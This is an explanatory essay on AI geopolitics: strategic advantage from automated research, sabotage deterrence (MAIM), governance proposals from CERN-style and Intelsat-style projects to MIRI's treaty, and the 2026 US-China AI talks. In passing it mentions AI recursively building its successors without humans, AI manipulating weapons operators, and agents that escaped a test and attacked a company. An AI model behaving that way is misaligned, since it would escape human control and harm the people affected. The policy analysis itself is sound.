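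The result would be what Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* calls a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that even nuclear-armed opponents could not resist it.

Simple arithmetic shows why the first step matters most. If a country is L months ahead when its research becomes k times faster, it makes k × L months of progress, at the old pace, before its rival reaches the same point. With a seven-month lead and a tenfold increase in speed:

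10 × 7 = 70 months

That is almost six years of progress. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and AI can't make those experiments finish instantly. If research only doubled in speed, the same lead would amount to 14 months of progress. The rival could also steal or distil some of what the leader had learned.

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage while the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the gap before research is automated may be a poor guide to the gap afterwards. They are right that today's lead can't settle the question, though nobody knows how much automation would speed up research.

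The military steps are also uncertain. Factories still have to build any new designs, and nuclear weapons let a weaker country threaten terrible damage. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Any such attack would have to work almost perfectly. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads, so destroying 99% of them would leave about six. Not all of those could reach the United States, but an American president could not test the plan beforehand.

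Amodei also answers that a country might take over others with surveillance and propaganda alone, without giving them a clear moment to retaliate. This scenario is harder to rule out than a perfect first strike, but it is also vaguer.

Economic dominance would be slower and need no war. Amodei thinks powerful AI might raise growth to 10–20% a year. The United States now produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it grew by 15% a year and everyone else by 3%, it would produce half after about ten years. That would require other countries to miss out on most of the growth, but they could share in it by buying American AI or running open-weight models. An American government that wanted to dominate would therefore have to restrict access to AI as well as stay ahead.

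The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. American leaders had few bombs at first and did not want another war. A lead in AI might be easier to exploit, because a government can use AI in small steps, such as stealing secrets or disabling a port, without destroying a city.

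### Who would hold the leader to its promises?

A single leader can also shut out its allies, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons. British and Canadian scientists helped develop the bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that British and American collaboration would continue after the war. In 1946 Congress, which did not know about the agreement, passed a law that ended the collaboration. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built its own hydrogen bomb.

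Amodei's 2024 proposal to share AI's benefits takes "Atoms for Peace" as a model, but under that programme the United States changed the terms of a long-term promise. In 1963 it agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear plant for 30 years. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and in 1982 the two governments arranged for France to supply the fuel instead. The United States had good reasons to object to India's test, but a later Congress could change the terms of a promise to share AI's benefits in the same way.

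Adversaries have even less reason to rely on American promises. Hendrycks and Khoja say Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superhuman AI only for peaceful purposes. The most reliable promises would be the ones the leader could not easily take back. An ally that already has a copy of a model and the chips to run it is safer than one with only a contract for access. Inspectors could check whether the leader was keeping a promise to limit its own systems. Suppliers such as ASML also give their governments some leverage, but it would shrink if AI helped the leader make its own substitutes.

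### One dominant country or a balance of power?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether a dominant country makes the world safer. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so severe partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. His idea became the basis of hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a dominant country keeps trade open and enforces rules because it gains the most from order, and that weaker countries seldom fight it because they expect to lose.

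Balance-of-power theorists, such as Kenneth Waltz, think weaker countries will resist a dominant one. Weaker countries can't be sure how it will behave, now or under its next government, so they arm themselves or join together against it.

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991" in which even hostile countries would eventually find it better to accept the coalition's offer, an idea close to hegemonic stability theory. The years after 1991 give it some support, since for a long time no alliance tried to match American power and many countries wanted to join the American side. The scholar Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that countries balance against threats rather than power as such. By his account, Germany and Japan accept American strength because they don't expect the United States to attack them. Orders like the one in June 2026, which treated allies the same as adversaries, would make that acceptance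 harder to keep.

A leader in AI might also be less generous than earlier dominant powers. The United States needed its allies' workers, soldiers, bases and markets during the Cold War, so it had an interest in their prosperity. If AI could do much of the work its allies did, the leader would need other countries less, just as a ruler with robot soldiers would need fewer citizens.

### Deterrence by sabotage

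Rivals might act before they find out how a dominant country would treat them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival become the sole owner of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which worked for the US military.

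They describe a series of steps that a worried government could take:

1. Spy on the rival's project.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data.
3. Attack it openly with cyberweapons, perhaps through a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Bomb the data centres.
5. Threaten or attack other targets, which could lead to a wider war.

Governments would deter each other by showing that they were ready to escalate through these steps. They would also tell each other what they would not tolerate, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. A country could stay a few months ahead without doing this. So they argue mainly against seeking a decisive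 lead, and they oppose a secret American project to achieve one because they expect China to try to stop it.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a government attacks before its rival has used the new AI at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers this kind of deterrence to a race, partly because the threat of such early sabotage makes both sides go slower, while a race makes them go faster.

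### Would sabotage keep the peace?

Governments have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three cases: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber operations against North Korea. Sabotage delayed these programmes more often than it deterred them. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges by 2010, but Iran replaced them, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Germany was never close to a bomb, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. Delay could still matter in AI, because a project that loses a year could also lose its lead.

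Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China can reliably see how close the other is to superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Work is also spread over many companies and sites, and important advances may happen too quickly for intelligence agencies to report. Spying is itself dangerous, because a government can't easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its project or copy it.

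A government could miss a rival's real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. For example, Arnold suggests that if China bought many advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a push towards superintelligence. The high stakes make attacks on harmless projects more likely. If China's leaders thought American domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict a strike would cause, they would have reason to strike if they saw more than a 10% chance of domination. Even if their estimates were accurate, about nine in ten strikes at that threshold would hit projects that would never have led to domination.

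Political scientists at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, also object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a government, which would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. David Abecassis agrees, and adds that AI might improve itself in days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put this at months or years. They say that much of the danger comes from building superintelligence rather than from their proposals, because frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway. Clear warnings and inspections would at least make those governments less likely to attack by mistake. They also don't think the limits have to be precise, since American generals have deterred cyberattacks on the power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

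They are right that China wouldn't need a published theory before sabotaging an American project. But their proposals would work only if each side left itself open to attack. They advise governments not to protect data centres so heavily that it looks like a major escalation, yet American companies need strong security to keep their models safe from spies and criminals. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better defences made secret sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be much more dangerous.

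The main lesson for the case for a democratic lead is that the last part of a lead may be the most dangerous to gain. Amodei's proposed law to stop AI from taking over its own development would also remove China's best reason for an attack, provided China could check that American companies obeyed it.

### One Western project or several?

Some people who want democracies to lead in AI would combine Western developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse than several. It calls its analysis rough and the overall question very unclear.

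A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would also be a more attractive target, so China might attack sooner and try harder. Forethought points out that the government could instead require several companies to have strong security, or provide it for them.

The effect on racing is just as uncertain. A single project would end most competition among Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete, and companies would lose a reason to expose each other's mistakes. Combining all the chips would speed up American research and could create a lead large enough to allow a pause. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might combine its own developers or blockade Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop.

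Forethought is most confident about the danger of concentrated power. A single project would be closer to the government, have no Western competitor and be under less pressure to sell its best models to outsiders. This would make it easier to keep exclusive access to those models and harder to discover hidden loyalties in them. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could later withdraw that permission, whereas competing companies sell their products because they need the money.

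This seems the strongest consideration, since the claimed benefits of a single project depend heavily on how China would respond. But having several companies protects better against a company that wants power than against a government that does. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the same department. With several suppliers, no company can dictate to the government, but a company's refusal may not stop it either, so the limits on government have to come from law.

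### Is a democracy the least bad leader?

Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that some country will probably get far ahead, and that a democracy with competing companies, courts and elections is the least dangerous one. Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs even though it can also attack it. He doesn't think a balance between equal powers would be safe enough, because each government could still use AI to repress its own people.

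This reply is persuasive when the comparison is with a one-party state that has the same lead. A Chinese developer could not have taken its government to court and won, as Anthropic did before Judge Lin. But the reply depends on American companies staying close to each other. Automated research could leave China far behind, but it could just as easily let one American company leave the others behind. The reply also depends on courts and legislatures keeping up. Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which was fast for a court but might be slow for a crisis involving AI. Finally, it depends on enough soldiers and officials remaining in their jobs for a refusal to matter. Limits on the American president have also weakened, according to recent ratings.

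Foreigners would have no vote in any of this. They have some protection now because the American lead is small. A government only several months ahead can't ignore its rivals, and an ally it mistreats can find a substitute that is nearly as good. A decisive lead would remove these outside checks and leave only the domestic ones, which AI might also weaken. The case for trusting a democratic leader is therefore stronger when its lead is small, as it is now, than when nobody could challenge it.

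## What other arrangements have been proposed?

The main alternatives to a democratic lead would share control of advanced AI among several countries, open its ownership to investors everywhere, or limit its development by treaty. China has also proposed a new international organisation to set rules for AI. Most of these plans would require the United States to accept limits on its power. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to hold talks, to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions.

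### CERN and Intelsat

Writers who want an international AI project often take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Twelve European countries founded it in the 1950s. Each member has one vote in its council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. These policies suit basic science, but a frontier model has commercial and military value from the start, and publishing one would also give it to attackers. Under CERN's voting rule, the United States would have only one vote even though it would have to supply much of the money and technology.

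Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a precedent that gave the United States more control. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to run the first global system of communications satellites. Members received satellite service, technical information and a return on their investment. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, which required support from at least some European members.

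For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. The United States got favourable terms at the start by promising to renegotiate later, and the new agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40%. By then Intelsat covered every continent. A Soviet rival launched in 1971 never became large.

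Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls unfinished, applies this design to AI. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, and the project would sell the rest. Companies could buy shares, but only governments could vote.

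The United States could win most votes alone. However, decisions about a model's goals, its deployment or the release of its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. To stop the United States from taking over the project, every founding government would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model, if technically feasible, and divide it among the founders so that no country could use it alone. But a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and half the data centres would be in the United States.

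Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that stopped such training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Members would end AI trade with countries that refused. Losing that trade would be a serious penalty, but it would deter secret training only if the training was likely to be discovered.

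Forethought's plan would still have democracies lead, but would share ownership more widely. China could join, but not as a founder, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development, a drawback Forethought accepts because it wants the project to be far enough ahead to pause when necessary. Allies would get a real say, which they lacked during the June 2026 order, but China would have much the same reasons to race as it has now.

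The United States chose to share satellites without much pressure from its allies, because it wanted influence in poorer countries and needed other governments to permit ground stations. A similar arrangement for advanced AI would bring it money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Forethought thinks the United States depends on its allies more for advanced AI than it did for satellites. But American companies already get most of what they need from allies through ordinary trade, so the government has little reason to give those allies votes in return unless they threaten to withhold something.

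### Shares for everyone

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave development to private companies and let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the race model described earlier, suggests several classes of share. Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each, but shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be open only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. No foreign country could own more than, say, 20% of a company.

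The company's home government would still make the safety rules and could stop the company from selling a dangerous product. It would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make that promise harder to break, the company would place data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort. Bostrom also hopes that rich and powerful shareholders would defend the company's property rights because they would lose money if a government took it over.

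He answers the obvious objection, that shareholders are richer than most people, with a comparison. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same share, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a government AI project equally and foreigners owned none of it, the coefficient would be:

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

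Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, so his model would be slightly less unequal. But this measures how widely the profits would be spread, and someone too poor to buy shares would have no say under either system. Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for such people. Those people would still have to compete with much richer investors for influence.

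Bostrom also concedes that the host government might restrict sales abroad, which is the main problem for foreign users. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in Anthropic by June 2026, but the order against foreign access still applied to Qataris. Foreign shareholders can therefore share in a company's profits without any right to use its best models. The main advantage of Bostrom's plan is that much of it already exists. Several large AI companies have sold shares to the public, and Anthropic is preparing to do so.

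### Slowing or stopping by treaty

A treaty could limit AI development whoever owned the companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide the most detailed draft. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty would set limits on training according to the number of calculations used:

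- Governments would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train V3, so the treaty would prohibit even a repeat of that 2024 training run. People could keep using existing models.

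To detect cheating, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations, so they would need about 100 weeks to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Going faster would require more chips, and keeping them outside a monitored data centre would already break the treaty.

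These limits would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as many calculations each year to reach the same level of ability. The time until a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations would take only 10²², and so need no permission, is the value of n for which:

3ⁿ = 100

n ≈ 4.2 years

The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. This is probably its weakest part, because inspectors can look for a large data centre, but an idea may exist only in a researcher's head or on a laptop. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people do this work, and that governments could interview them and encourage them to report violations. People in a free society would find such monitoring hard to accept.

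An executive council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries might join the council later, but until then they would have to obey limits they couldn't vote on. If a country broke the rules, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger measures to disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead and that its surveillance powers could be abused, but they think racing is more dangerous. They also say the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

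A milder proposal has more support inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies, helped by two policy organisations, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) reports that the letter drew more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development before competition made joint restraint impossible. About six weeks later, Amodei made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

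Truthout, a left-wing news site, objects that such an effort could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. This is a real risk, because the companies know most about their own models. It is a good reason to give inspectors the kind of access that Scher and colleagues propose, but it does little to justify letting the same companies set the pace of development.

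### China's organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea, which Trump did not attend. According to Liberal.gr (2025), a Greek news site, Xi said the organisation could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

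In his reported remarks, Xi described aims but did not explain how members would vote, whether they would have any right to use Chinese models, or who would check that governments followed the rules. His offer should appeal to countries that can't afford frontier AI and had no part in the American plans. But a public good is something everyone can use, and in October 2026 China proposed requiring export licences for the weights of its largest models. If Beijing could withhold those weights whenever it chose, members would be in much the same position as America's allies were in June.

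China can create such an organisation without the United States, but the organisation could do little about the most advanced models unless its rules bound American developers. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI and has considered telling members of Pax Silica to stay out of competing initiatives.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Accountability | Access | Speed | Safety | Feasibility |
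|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic lead | American voters, courts and Congress | At the discretion of US companies and officials | Fast, unless developers use the lead to slow down | Depends on how the leader uses its time | Largely exists |
| CERN-style laboratory | Member governments, with one vote each | Wide, if it publishes its models | Probably slow | Less racing among members, more risk of misuse | Low |
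| Intelsat for AI | Nine governments, with an American majority | Good for members, restricted for others | Faster, with an option to pause | Allies can block risky deployments | Low without strong pressure from allies |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders and the host government | Subject to the host's export rules | About as now | Depends on the host's rules | High, and partly in place |
| Treaty to halt development | The American and Chinese governments | Existing models stay available | Stops at the frontier | Strong if inspections work | Very low at present |
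| China's organisation | Member governments, by rules not yet clear | Promised but not guaranteed | Little direct effect | Depends on its rules | Easy to start, hard to extend to American developers |

The United States has the least reason to accept the plans that would restrict it most, while Bostrom's is easy to adopt because it would change little for foreign users. None of the plans would make AI accountable to most of the world's people. Even the treaty, which would do the most to reduce the danger of a race, would give one of its two vetoes to a government that its own citizens can't remove.

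### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to give up a lead in atomic weapons that was much larger than its current lead in AI. In June 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the factories that made material for bombs.

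The idea came from an earlier report for the State Department, shaped largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under its plan, only the international authority could run uranium plants. Any plant run by a country would therefore be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out whether it was meant for electricity or weapons. MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips works in the same way.

Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment and that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the new controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

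The Soviet government had reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. American allies held most of the votes in the United Nations, so without a veto the Soviet Union could be outvoted and punished. Foreign inspectors would see Soviet factories and military sites. The Soviet Union would also have to stop its own bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs. Even if the Americans later destroyed them, they would still know how to make more. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and may never have intended to accept any plan that ended it.

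In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, at least twice the lead that Anthropic hopes for in AI, and the Soviet Union still did not accept American terms. The order of concessions was a large part of the problem. Amodei's 2024 "entente" has a similar order, since the democracies would first gain military superiority and then invite their adversaries to stop competing. China could also object to Forethought's project for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan, which is that American allies would dominate the voting. Scher and colleagues avoid these problems by giving China a veto and by building up to their treaty in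 stages, starting with steps to increase trust and openness.

AI would be harder to control than uranium in one respect, because governments can guard uranium, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them onto a hard drive. Advanced chips are more like uranium because only a few factories can make them, so most serious plans for inspection begin with chips.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents.

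The United States and China published separate accounts of their talks, which agree on the substance. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly set a limit, saying that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

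On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at that year's summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

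The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but the quoted words do not mention military decisions.

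The leaders could put an agreement in writing when they wanted to. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Bessent's version is best treated as one side's account of a conversation until China confirms it.

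Even if Bessent's account is exact, the understanding may change little. He did not define a "major" operation, and a single drone strike might not count as one. The Pentagon's existing directive already requires human judgement over the use of force without requiring a person to approve each attack. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the US government announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army also wants AI to speed up its decisions. He supports the understanding, but thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

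### Does the incident channel work?

The channel does not appear to be working yet. On 10 November, nearly seven weeks after the announcement, Bessent said the two countries were still creating it, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the channel is ready, and neither has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

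More basically, the governments may not know about an incident themselves. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress, and the voluntary agreement that companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadlines for reporting. If another swarm of agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, the US government might learn about it from the Chinese government.

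The US government also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, its main testing centre, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised testing centre like CAISI. A useful channel would therefore need both countries to adopt domestic reporting rules, which either could do without waiting for the other.

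### Does a wide lead help negotiations?

Anthropic expects a wide American lead to improve the prospects for safety talks with China. The theory is reasonable, since a government that can't win a race has more to gain from rules that limit the winner. The opposing theory is that countries accept limits only when they fear each other. A country that is far ahead can dictate terms, but the country behind may refuse them and try to catch up, as the Soviet Union did.

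The recent talks don't settle the matter, because the American lead has not changed enough. It was several months in both 2024 and 2026. Over that period, however, AI agents attacked real organisations, prominent people called for regulation, and Trump and Xi began to meet often. Their fourth meeting of 2026 is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Berkowitz reads the September deal as the two countries acknowledging each other as serious competitors, and that reading supports the case for parity.

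Anthropic's supporters can point out that pressure did not stop the talks. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent still reported an agreement afterwards. He also told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". But as far as the public knows, China gave up nothing in Shenzhen that it wanted to keep. Pressure may have a greater effect on negotiations over real limits, such as a cap on training or foreign inspections of data centres.

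During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union reached arms agreements both when the United States was far ahead and when its lead had narrowed. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two countries agreed with Britain to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and it agreed with the United States to limit them. Both agreements were narrower than the Baruch Plan, and neither required one side to disarm before the other. Each country could check the other's compliance from a distance, by detecting explosions or photographing missile silos from space.

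On this evidence, the size of the lead matters less than what each side has to give up and whether the other can check that it has done so. Talks about chips and data centres might produce commitments that can be checked. Compliance with the Shenzhen understanding can't be checked, because satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show whether an officer or a computer decided to fire.
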